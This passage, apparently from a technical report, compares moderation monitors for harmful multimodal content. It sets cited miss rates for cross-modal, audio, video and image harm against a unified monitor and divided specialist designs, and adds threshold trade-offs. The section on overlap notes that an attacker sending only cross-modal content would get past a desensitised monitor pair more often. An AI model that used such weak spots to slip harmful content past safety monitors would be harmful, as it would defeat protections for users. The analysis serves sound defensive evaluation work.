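The 20% miss rate assumed for the unified monitor is realistic only if the monitor has had suitable training. For *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 2,100 image-text pairs with cross-modal harm and trained a 7-billion-parameter monitor partly on it. They tested the monitor on separate items from the collection, mixed with harmless pairs. Its accuracy and F1 scores imply that it missed 19% of harmful posts, 16% of harmful requests to a chatbot, and 35% of harmful exchanges with one. OpenAI's moderation model caught fewer than 1% of the harmful items in each group.

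The next table puts measured miss rates into the example in place of the 20%. The divided design's total stays at 13.75%.

| Source of the miss rate | Cross-modal harm missed | Unified monitor's total |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues: MiShield, sets of images | 8% | 11.1% |
| Cui and colleagues: ShieldVLM, posts | 19% | 12.2% |
| Wang and colleagues: GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 27% | 13.0% |
| Cui and colleagues: ShieldVLM, exchanges | 35% | 13.7% |
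| Palaskar and colleagues: general models | 45% to 80% | 14.8% to 18.3% |
| Wang and colleagues: average of 15 models | 61% | 16.4% |
| Wang and colleagues: OMNIGUARD-7B | 92% | 19.5% |

The figures for general models may be too high because they include "borderline" ratings as misses. ShieldVLM, like MiShield, was trained on material similar to its test, which gave it an advantage. A version of ShieldVLM trained without written reasoning did almost as well on Cui and colleagues' own collection but lost more than five points of accuracy on harmful content from elsewhere, so they suspect it had learned superficial patterns.

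In tests by Wang and colleagues, only three of the 15 models missed less than 35% of the harmful pairs. One of the three, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, also flagged 93% of harmless images with ordinary questions, so it barely distinguished harmful pairs from harmless ones.

The specialists' 60% also needs checking. If they missed all cross-modal harm, the divided design would miss 17.75% in total. The unified monitor would then miss less overall if it missed less than 75% of cross-modal harm, though OMNIGUARD-7B would still miss more. So a developer can't tell which design misses less harm by measuring only the unified monitor's cross-modal misses.

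#### Misses within one modality

Video could also reverse the ranking. The models that Wang and colleagues tested missed an average of 10% of harmful audio and 58% of harmful video. If the example's 15% were half audio and half video, a monitor with those rates would miss 34% of the category and 15.1% of all harmful content. But most of the test videos showed written requests, and nobody has tested video specialists on them. The 10% miss rate assumed for the specialists may therefore be too low.

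The example may overstate the specialists' accuracy on images, given the unified monitor's lead in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports one comparison in which ShieldGemma caught only 37.2% of harmful AI-generated images, well below the 91% assumed here. If the unified monitor matched the specialists within each modality, its total would fall to 9.75% and it would beat the divided design at any share of cross-modal harm.

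### Two copies of one monitor

Two copies of the unified monitor that always agree miss 12.25%, the same as one copy. Real copies can occasionally disagree. Alotaibi and Ahmed turned off deliberate randomness in a language model that judged whether answers were harmful, then sent it the same requests twice. Its verdict changed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs.

If two copies disagreed on 4.7% of harmful items, the second would catch what the first missed in about half of those cases. The pair would then miss 12.25% − 2.35% = 9.9%, almost twice the 5.1% that the two different designs would miss with a correlation of 0.3. Most of the benefit would come from borderline items, and a single copy with a slightly lower threshold would probably catch many of them.

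### Overlap at the same false-alarm rate

If the thresholds don't change, the overlapping pair stays in first place whatever the miss rates are. But the operator has to make both monitors less sensitive to keep false alarms at their original level.

Suppose this raises every miss rate in the example by half. If the pair's misses have a correlation of 0.3, or the highest possible value where 0.3 is impossible, the pair would miss 8.4% of harmful content, still less than the unified monitor's 12.25%. But it would miss 30% of cross-modal harm, or 27% if the misses were independent, compared with 20% for the unified monitor alone. An attacker who sends only cross-modal content would therefore succeed more often against the pair.

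The operator can avoid this by leaving the unified monitor at its original sensitivity for inputs that combine modalities and reducing the specialists' sensitivity to those inputs instead. This reduces protection only slightly, because the specialists catch little of the cross-modal harm that the unified monitor misses.
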